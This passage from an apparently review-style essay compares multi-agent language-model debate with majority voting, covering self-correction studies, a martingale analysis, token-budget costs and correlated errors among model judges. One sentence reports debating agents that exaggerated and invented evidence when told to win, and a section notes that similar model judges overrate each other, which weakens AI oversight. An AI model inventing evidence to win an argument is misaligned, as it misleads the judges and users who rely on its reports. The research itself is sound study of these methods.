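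These tests suit assigned opposition unusually well because the researchers chose questions on which the first idea is usually wrong. When the first answer is right, the opponent has to argue for something false, and the method relies on the judge to notice the error. The debaters did best when the prompt encouraged disagreement without requiring it on every point. Adding a third and a fourth debater lowered the translation scores, apparently because the models lost track of the longer discussion.

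*SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) makes the strength of opposition between agents adjustable. A human moderator chooses the subject, and two agents argue opposite positions at a "contentiousness" level between 0 and 1. At 0.9, GPT-4 stressed the risks of gene editing and said it should not be allowed. At 0.5 it weighed benefits against risks, and at 0 it was entirely supportive. The debate begins at 0.9, and the software divides the level by 1.2 after each round. The debate stops when the level reaches 0.1 or when a language model's scores for the quality of the arguments stop improving. The formula alone would allow twelve rounds of rebuttal, but the debate on regulating AI in research took only three to five.

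Chang's medical example shows why a moderator might lower the contentiousness setting. GPT-4 and Bard received the same patient details, including yellow skin, dark urine and a history of unsterile injections. Bard diagnosed jaundice and GPT-4 diagnosed hepatitis. After two rounds, Bard accepted hepatitis because jaundice can be a symptom of it. Hepatitis was also the diagnosis in the patient's record. The moderator then reduced contentiousness to 0.3, and the agents jointly recommended liver function tests and a hepatitis panel to confirm the diagnosis.

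This is a single case, and Chang gives no accuracy rate for the 4,921 patient records in the data set, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works. Chang also argues that debate removes hallucinations because two agents are extremely unlikely to agree on a false premise. That likelihood depends on how independent their errors are. If each agent is wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4%, but if they always make the same errors, both will be wrong on 20% and no disagreement will reveal the mistake.

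### Models with different knowledge

Copies of one model store the same facts, but two different models might each store facts that the other lacks. Du and colleagues had Bard and ChatGPT debate 20 GSM8K problems. Working separately, Bard solved 11 and ChatGPT solved 14. Together they solved 17. The sample is tiny, and copies of ChatGPT also improved when they debated one another, so the experiment doesn't show how much Bard's different training contributed.

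Later work also supports the idea. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReConcile, another system inspired by Minsky, in which different models hold a round-table discussion and try to convince one another. Its developers found that using different underlying models was critical to its performance.

Variety among models helps only if an agent that lacks a fact can recognise which of its peers has it. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a message from a different model can provide useful evidence that copies of the receiving model could not. This evidence creates the potential for improvement, but accuracy rises only if the receiving agent can use it without its answers becoming less stable.

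### Can models correct themselves?

All four explanations require an agent to recognise a better answer. Huang and colleagues give reason to doubt that models can do this reliably. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

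Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never revised an answer that was already right. Without this help, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They also suggest that asking a model to find problems can itself push it away from a good answer.

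The same weakness could undermine a debate. An agent that can't tell whether its own solution is correct may not be able to tell whether a peer's is better, and each round gives it another chance to abandon a correct answer.

Newer evidence is more favourable to self-correction. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five more recent models on six benchmarks and found that a second attempt helped on average. It helped most on a logic task where the model must make a formula true by choosing true or false for each variable. A solution to this task is hard to find but easy to check. The second attempt removed about 66% of the errors on this task, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

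Where checking was harder, the gains were smaller and less reliable. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. The strongest models in the study, from Google's Gemini Pro line, also gained less than most of the others, perhaps because they had fewer errors to fix. These results weaken Huang's general conclusion but support the explanation behind it, that self-correction depends on whether the model can judge an answer. Stav and colleagues did not compare a second attempt with sampling more answers.

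Defenders of debate can reply that reading a peer's answer is different from rereading one's own, because the peer provides new input. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers some support. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 mistakes in a user's message would recover from only about 28 of them in its own text.

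But Tsui inserted these mistakes deliberately, and many were simple. When models reviewed real errors of their own, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Most of the errors they missed may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, which a copy of the model would share. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, which takes less computation than running a second agent, also reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

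A peer's answer adds new evidence only if the peer knows or has worked out something that the model reading it hasn't. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examined debates in which copies of one model judged whether a set of documents supported a statement. The second round added little that was new. Depending on the benchmark, debate did better than a fixed baseline, did worse, or made no clear difference.

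Many current models also do some of this arguing by themselves. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a conversation between different perspectives as they work through a problem. When the researchers rewarded models only for accurate reasoning, this conversational behaviour increased. Models' reasoning also improved faster when the researchers first trained them on dialogue rather than monologues. These findings support the idea that argument improves reasoning, though the argument may not need to be between separate models.

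## The case that voting explains debate's gains

Sceptics of debate think that nearly all of its gains come from collecting several answers. If they are right, a user could skip the discussion, take a vote and get the same accuracy for less money. Huang and colleagues found early support for this on GSM8K, where a debate did no better than a vote over the same number of answers.

The sceptics accept that debate usually beats a single answer, and most of their own experiments confirm it, but they argue that a single answer is the wrong baseline.

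### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. If it makes three attempts, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is right in both cases, so a vote among three succeeds 64.8% of the time. A vote among nine succeeds 73.3% of the time, even though each attempt is still right only 60% of the time.

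Voting also makes a model that is usually wrong even less accurate. If the model is right 40% of the time, a vote among three is right 35.2% of the time and a vote among nine is right 26.7% of the time.

The effect of voting therefore depends on how often the model is right on each question, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of a test's questions and 40% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote among three answers raises accuracy on the easier half to 89.6% and lowers it on the harder half to 35.2%, for an average of 62.4%. With nine answers, accuracy is 98.0% on the easier half and 26.7% on the harder half, for an average of 62.3%, so the six extra answers cost money without improving the average.

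Voting works better when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and never makes the same mistake twice. At least two of three attempts are right 35.2% of the time, as before. But another 43.2% of the time, exactly one attempt is right and the vote is a three-way tie. Picking at random gets a third of those ties right, which brings the vote's accuracy to 49.6%, almost 10 percentage points better than a single attempt.

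Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version of this. Let *K* be the number of possible answers, *N* the number of voters, and Δ the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. If *N* is greater than *K*/Δ², the vote is right with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²)

The probability that the vote picks the right answer approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, even if each voter is usually wrong, as long as the right answer is the most likely one. The guarantee is weak for small groups. With four options and a 20-point lead for the right answer, it applies only to groups of more than 100 voters, although in practice voting starts to help with far fewer.

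All of these figures assume that the voters err independently, which copies of one model may not do.

### Why belief stays level in a debate

Choi and colleagues also describe the discussion mathematically. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Suppose three copies of a model each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% belief in the right answer. To respond, an agent draws a set of probabilities at random around its beliefs (from a Dirichlet distribution) and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Over many attempts, it answers correctly 60% of the time.

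Every agent then sees all three answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. There are four possible outcomes:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13, or 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13, or 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13, or 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13, or 46.2% |

Weighted by their probabilities, these beliefs average exactly 60%. The agents give an average of 1.8 right answers out of 3, the same proportion as in their existing weights, so adding these answers leaves the expected share unchanged. The next round works the same way, starting from the beliefs the last one produced. Some debates move towards the right answer and others away from it, but the average stays the same however long they last.

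Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. A classic example is the share of one colour in Pólya's urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The proof for debates requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, which is true of identical copies that all see one another. Choi and colleagues extend the result to groups of unlike agents, using a measure of the whole group's belief.

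Even when belief stays level, a vote at the end can be less accurate than a vote at the start. After the exchange, all three agents have seen the same answers, so their next answers are more alike and a vote gains less from combining them. In the example, a vote is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.6% after it. If the agents had started with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which give their peers' answers much more influence, the later vote would be right only about 62.5% of the time.

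The theorem questionably assumes that agents count their peers' answers and ignore the reasons, so a wrong answer influences them as much as a right one. In the bakery problem, agent B changed its answer because A's working included a subtraction that B had left out, and the theorem doesn't account for this. If good reasoning persuades agents more often than bad reasoning does, belief in the right answer will rise over the rounds. The theorem therefore describes a debate among agents that can't tell good arguments from bad, and only experiments can show whether real models can.

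Choi and colleagues measured how much a better rule might help. In one version, any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Over five rounds, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from about 71% to 83%, well above the 77% that voting achieved. But this rule requires an answer key, so the practical versions relied on the majority answer instead. Agents either kept any answer that matched the majority or switched to the majority answer with 30% probability. Both rules improved a two-round debate from 73% to 76%, slightly less than voting alone, which is about what one would expect from rules that treat the majority answer as correct.

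In the main experiment, five copies of a model took seven tests, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Averaged over the tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a vote over the five initial answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0% alone, 69.9% with debate and 72.4% with the vote. The debates had two rounds after the initial answers, so each debate used fifteen answers, while the vote used only five.

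For Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting led by about 2 points even without arithmetic. It is fairer to conclude that discussion rarely helped than that it did harm.

### Reading peers leaves less room to think

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, point out a cost that the martingale argument ignores. They consider systems in which an agent has a fixed number of tokens, its window, for everything it reads and writes about a question. In a debate with *n* agents, the room left for reasoning is

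*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

where *W* is the window, *q* the length of the question, *m* the average length of a peer's message and *c* a small fixed overhead. A voter reads only the question, so for a voter the term with *m* disappears.

Suppose the window is 4,000 tokens, the question takes 200, the overhead is 100 and each message takes 400. A voter has 3,700 tokens to reason with. An agent in a debate of five has 2,100, and an agent in a debate of nine has 500.

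Whether this matters depends on how long a solution has to be. Nguyen and colleagues capped the length of single agents' answers at various points and found an S-shaped curve. Accuracy is close to zero when the agent has no room to finish, rises steeply around the length of a typical solution and then flattens out. They describe it with the formula

accuracy = *p* × *g*^κ / (*g*^κ + *g*₀^κ)

where *p* is the accuracy with unlimited room, *g*₀ is the room at which the agent reaches half of that, and κ sets how steep the rise is. If *p* is 80%, *g*₀ is 600 tokens and κ is 3, the voter in the example is right 79.7% of the time, the agent in a group of five 78.2%, and the agent in a group of nine 29.3%.

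A debate can beat a vote of the same size only if reading peers raises *p* enough to make up for the lost room. In the example, a group of five needs an increase of about 1.5 points, which seems achievable. For a group of nine, no increase is large enough, because even an agent that was always right with unlimited room would be right only 37% of the time with 500 tokens.

To test the theory, Nguyen and colleagues ran five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four reasoning tests, at 980 combinations of window and group size. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. In a statistical test, voting was clearly better in 57% of cases and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. The researchers also measured directly whether reading a peer's response raised an agent's accuracy when the room to reason was held fixed, and found small effects in both directions.

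Voting's lead over debate depended heavily on the size of the window. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, voting led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens and by less than 1 point with 6,000, and the methods remained level up to 32,000. If each agent has its own window and reading does not reduce the space for reasoning, the theory no longer predicts any penalty for larger groups. The argument is a good reason not to hold a debate on a tight token budget, but it gives little guidance when the budget is generous.

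### Experiments with equal budgets

Choi and colleagues gave debate more computation than voting, but debate still did not outperform it. Other researchers have tried to give both methods equal computation.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five published debate methods, including those of Du and Liang, on nine benchmarks with four models. Each method made about six calls to the model per question. No method beat a single answer from a model told to think step by step in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Voting did better still in most cases where it was possible. (The researchers left it out of the programming tests because two correct programs can look quite different.)

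Zhang and colleagues told the single agents and the voters to think step by step, but not the agents in Du's debate method. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the method scored 74.7% on the MMLU exam and voting scored 82.1%. When the debating agents got the same instruction, their score rose to 84.1%. Across the seven benchmarks on which voting was possible, the instruction raised debate's average by nearly 3 points to 80.5%, enough to close the gap with voting, which averaged 80.4%.

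Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing models, choosing at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent responded. Du's form of debate then averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when every agent was GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when every agent was Llama. They report this as a 6.4% improvement, which is relative to the mean of the two single-model debates. The gain over the better one was 2.4 points. More importantly, they did not test a vote over answers from both models without debate, so it is unclear whether the mixture helped the discussion or would have helped any vote.

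*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Each model was given the same 100 questions from each of four tests. In the debates, three agents answered in each of three rounds, for nine answers in all. The votes were also taken over nine answers, each produced independently.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
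|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Only the difference on common-sense questions is too large to attribute to chance. Debate therefore gave nearly the same accuracy as voting, but took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens. The debating agents wrote about as much as the voting agents, and almost all of the extra tokens came from reading one another's answers.

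Mixing different models was useful, but voting provided the benefit without any discussion. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 groups of three different models and compared each group's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. The votes averaged 89.4% and the debates 88.4%, and a second set of questions gave nearly the same gap. Some teams of weak models outperformed their best member by a wide margin, but voting added more to that member's score (16.4 points) than debate did (13.5). Groups of five agents drawn from four models did about equally well with either method.

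The transcripts show that the agents learned something from one another. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that debate leaves their belief in the right answer unchanged on average. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat. Debate helped, but additional independent answers helped about as much for the same number of generations.

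Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that could have misled them. Some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn, so the debate transcripts filled the models' context windows. The agents then returned empty answers, which the software marked as wrong. In the main comparison, debate at first appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points. Rerunning the affected cases with a larger window reduced the gap to 0.06 points and raised one model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 24% to 82%.

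They also repeated Du's biography test, this time scoring a vote-like alternative to debate. Judges checked every claim in nine independently written biographies against a reference article and pooled the results. Among claims the article could confirm or contradict, 64.6% were correct, compared with 55.6% for debate and 54.6% for a single biography. But a pool of claims from nine texts can't replace a biography for a reader.

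The most negative results come from *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026). Ten copies of a small model answered a question and revised their answers twice before voting. Each copy saw the reasoning of the other nine in the debates, but only its own previous answer in the alternative. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which is a version of GSM8K with awkwardly large numbers, and from several difficult MMLU subjects.

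| Model | GSM-Hard, debate | GSM-Hard, revising alone | MMLU, debate | MMLU, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate scored lower in every case and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. In another condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, and Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard, higher than when it read reasoning about the problem it was solving. Debating agents often adopted the most common answer from the previous round. Qwen's agents did so 85.5% of the time on the MMLU questions. At least one of Ministral's agents had the right answer to 81% of those questions, but the team answered only 62% correctly.

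The set-up put debate at a disadvantage, however. An agent could write only 350 tokens per turn on GSM-Hard, and its peers saw at most about 140 tokens of its reasoning. If the software cuts a step from every peer's reasoning, an agent that missed that step can't learn it from them. All the results except Qwen's on GSM-Hard also come from samples of 100 questions. These experiments are therefore good evidence against debate between small models that exchange shortened messages, but weaker evidence about debate in which agents can read each other's full reasoning.

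### Evidence that discussion adds something

At least one equal-budget comparison favours debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in 34 arrangements that used up to about 20 times as much compute as a single answer. The single answer was right 64.3% of the time. Voting reached at most 68.7%, with ten samples, while debate reached 70.0%, with four agents and two rounds.

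Mixture-of-agents did best, at 71.4%. In this method, several copies of the model answer the question, then another set of copies reads all the answers and writes improved ones. This can repeat for several layers before a single copy writes the final answer. Each layer's prompts include only the previous layer's answers, so they don't keep growing as they do in a debate.

The researchers plotted accuracy against cost to find the methods whose accuracy no cheaper method could match. Most of these were mixture-of-agents, and debate was more efficient than voting as long as it had more agents than rounds. But debate led voting by 1.3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Mixture-of-agents' lead of 2.7 points is somewhat more convincing because several similar arrangements also did well.

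In the same experiments, no arrangement of Llama 3.1 8B agents scored above 53%, 11 points below a single answer from the 70B version. Some of those arrangements also cost more to run than that single answer. For these models, at least, the better first step for anyone who could afford it was to use the larger model, before trying debates or votes.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start from the martingale result and ask what a debate would have to do for that result not to apply. They define recoverable headroom as the share of questions on which at least one agent's initial answer is right but the majority is wrong. A debate gains when the agents adopt a minority's right answer or find one that nobody had at the start, and it loses when a correct majority switches to a wrong answer.

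For example, suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, a minority of agents has the right answer to another 15, and no agent has the right answer to the remaining 15. If a debate corrects 6 of the questions where a minority was right and 1 where no agent was, but gets 3 wrong that the vote had right, it finishes 4 ahead. If it gets 7 of those wrong, the two methods tie. A debate can therefore change many answers without improving average accuracy.

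Zhao and colleagues compared voting over twenty answers with debate among four agents on eight sets of questions. Qwen3-4B scored 71.6% with voting and 74.8% with debate, and OLMo 3 7B scored 58.2% and 60.1%. Much of Qwen's gain from debate comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate led by 20 points. Without that set, debate leads by 0.8 points, 78.3% to 77.5%. Both models did 3 to 4 points better with debate on the graduate-level science questions, but OLMo did better with voting on competition mathematics.

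Their more interesting experiment tests the martingale assumption directly. They took debates in which some initial answers were right and others wrong, and deleted every mention of an answer from the agents' reasoning. They then showed an agent either correct or incorrect reasoning of the same length. Both models, on both tests, leaned more towards the right answer after reading the correct reasoning. Counting answers can't explain this, because the answers had been removed. These models therefore respond to the quality of an argument, at least on questions where the agents start out divided.

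This ability may be fairly new or may depend on the model. In the same paper, the older Qwen2.5-3B did not improve over the rounds of a debate, much as Choi's model predicts, whereas Qwen3-4B stayed more accurate than its initial vote. Even a model that can judge arguments may not benefit from debate. In groups of OLMo models taking one mathematics test, a minority had the right answer on 3 to 6% of questions, but the debates still ended with lower accuracy than the initial vote.

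A different defence of debate is that researchers have been giving the agents the wrong goal. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of different models look for mistakes in another model's work, such as a mathematics problem that failed to meet its specification. When the agents tried to win, they exaggerated and invented evidence, and when they tried to agree, they dropped correct objections. A third version instructed each agent to supply evidence the other had missed and concede points the other got right. Software checked that their quotations were exact, and a judge then decided.

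Across six pairs of models, only the collaborative version did better on average than the stronger model in the pair did alone. Chen and colleagues report that it also beat voting at the same token budget. A second model can contribute more on this task than on most others, because a model that overlooks a certain kind of mistake will probably overlook it in all nine samples. Chen and colleagues calculate that a perfect judge could use the differences between two models to remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors.

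They also prove that collaborative debate can't do worse than competitive debate, but the proof assumes that the agents aim to give the judge useful information, and prompting them to do so doesn't ensure that they will.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models and tests | What the comparison held equal | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, seven tests | Number of agents (debate used more answers) | 76.9% | 73.8% |
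| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, seven tests, same prompt | Calls to the model | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 models, four tests | Number of answers | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | Estimated running time | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, eight sets of questions | Roughly, number of answers | 71.6% | 74.8% |

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the computation each method uses. A debate uses more than a vote with the same number of answers, because the debating agents also have to read each other's answers. In Ferreira's experiments, matching the two methods by tokens would have allowed about three times as many votes. Wunderlich and colleagues used estimated running time, which favors debate. A model can process a long prompt all at once but has to write its answer one token at a time, so reading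 adds many tokens but comparatively little time. The comparison by time also depends on the equipment, because Ferreira's nine voters could all work simultaneously, whereas each round of a debate had to wait for the previous one to finish.

The task matters too. Voting works best when a model usually knows how to get the answer but makes random slips, as Qwen did in arithmetic. It can't help when the model makes the same mistake most of the time, but a good argument from the minority could. The debates on graduate-level science and on finding other models' mistakes fit this pattern. Ferreira's voters had their clearest win on common-sense questions, which fit it less well because a single answer was wrong on more than a quarter of them.

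Scores also depended on the details of each set-up. The instruction to think step by step, the limit on message length and the size of the context window each changed them by more than most of the gaps in the table. A researcher who wants to know whether discussion helps can easily end up measuring the effect of one of these details instead.

A decisive test would use the same models and prompt for voting and debate, with enough tokens for every model to finish its answer. It would report the number of answers, tokens and running time separately, and match voting to debate on each measure in turn. It would also need far more questions than most of these experiments, which used between 100 and 1,000 per test. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 10% of questions, it takes about 4,000 questions for a 1-point lead to equal two standard errors.

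The test should also include a debate in which agents see their peers' answers without the reasoning. If that version does as well as the full debate, the arguments add nothing. Researchers should also count how often a debate reaches a right answer that does not appear among the independent samples generated within the same budget. Du's agents sometimes reached the right answer after all starting with wrong ones, but a few more samples might have produced the same answers.

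## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Voting and debate both need agents that fail on different questions. Suppose five models answer 100 questions and each gets 30 wrong. If they all miss the same 30, a majority vote gets 70 right, the same as each model alone. If no more than two models miss any given question, the vote gets all 100 right.

A debate has the same weakness, because no agent objects if all five give the same wrong answer. Copies of one model store the same facts, so they often make the same mistakes. Using models from different companies helps only if their mistakes differ.

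### How many votes a group is worth

Pollsters have a similar problem. Ten people from the same street tell them less about a country than ten people from all over it. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish published a formula for how much less, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to language models. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

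*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The correlation is 0 if one judge's errors tell you nothing about another's, and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same questions.

The formula comes from the variance of averaged errors. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of *m* independent judges has variance σ²/*m*. The average of *n* judges whose errors have correlation *r* has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which is larger than σ²/*n* when *r* is positive. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the number of effective votes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the same formula for judges that give scores instead of votes.

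| Average correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

With equally correlated judges, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two judges. At a correlation of 0.44, the limit is about 2.3, no matter how many judges are added.

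Kohli's nine judges were models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot replies, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, independent ones.

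In the main test, the vote among nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had the same error rates but made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On RewardBench and two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

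Some questions are hard for everyone, which would produce correlated errors even if the models were not especially alike. Shared difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the result. When Kohli controlled for how much the human annotators disagreed about each item, difficulty accounted for about 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

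Comparing the vote with the best judge slightly understates the benefit of voting, because nobody knows which judge is best without an answer key. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% in the main test, so the vote gains 4.5 points over picking a judge at random. A panel can also beat its best judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, made by combining several models with several prompts, to check product data for online shops. The panel outperformed every one of them, even though they were equivalent to only about 2.6 effective votes. A low number of effective votes therefore limits the gain from voting but doesn't rule it out.

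### Agreement on the same wrong answer

The correlation in Kish's formula measures only whether two models are wrong on the same question. Voting accuracy falls most when they also give the same wrong answer, because the correct answer can more easily outvote wrong answers that differ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. In data from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

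Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because good exam questions include wrong answers that tempt people too. But the cause of the agreement matters little to someone relying on a vote, since a tempting option hurts the vote as much as a shared flaw in training does.

Kim and colleagues also found that models agreed more if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models agreed more too, even when they came from different companies. They estimate that on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company has the larger effect, adding nearly 7 points, compared with about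 5 for the same difference in accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement one would expect from unrelated models of the same quality:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

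Goel and colleagues also use the probability a model gives to each option, which distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie. Suppose two models each put an average probability of 70% on the right answer to questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree on the right answer 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the time and on a wrong one 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓, or 3%, of the time, for a total of 52%. If the two models actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity score is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues found that this score rises as models become more capable.

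Errors in the answer key could also explain why more accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes, and this explanation is hard to rule out. A more accurate model has fewer errors left, and a larger share of them will be on questions where the key is wrong. Accurate models would all give the same correct answer to these questions and be marked wrong, which would make their mistakes look more alike than they are.

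### What a second model catches

Similar errors also affect how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the effect remained after controlling for accuracy. An agent reading a peer's draft in a debate is in much the same position, and is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself.

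Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this leaves an error undetected. If two models judge false claims and wrongly accept them at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *r* is again the correlation of their errors. The first term is the overlap one would get by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

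If models get better and more alike at the same time, each can dispute a smaller share of the other's errors, even though they have fewer errors in common. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept the same false claim 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8%, of the time. The second model therefore disputes 56% of the first one's errors. If two better models each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.5, both accept the same false claim 5.5% of the time, and the second disputes only 45% of the first one's errors.

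The better pair lets fewer errors through overall, so it is still preferable to the weaker one. But a larger share of its remaining errors go unchallenged, and agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that either is right. If models' accuracy and the correlation between their errors keep rising together, there will be fewer disagreements for debate to resolve.

A user also cannot find shared errors by examining the models' agreement more closely. If three judges all give an essay 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and all three may overrate it by 2. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all of them. Detecting one requires outside evidence or an additional assumption.

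Logic can sometimes reveal a shared error without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask models separately about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The test misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In their experiments, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, depending on the data, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

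### Fifteen models on Colombian law

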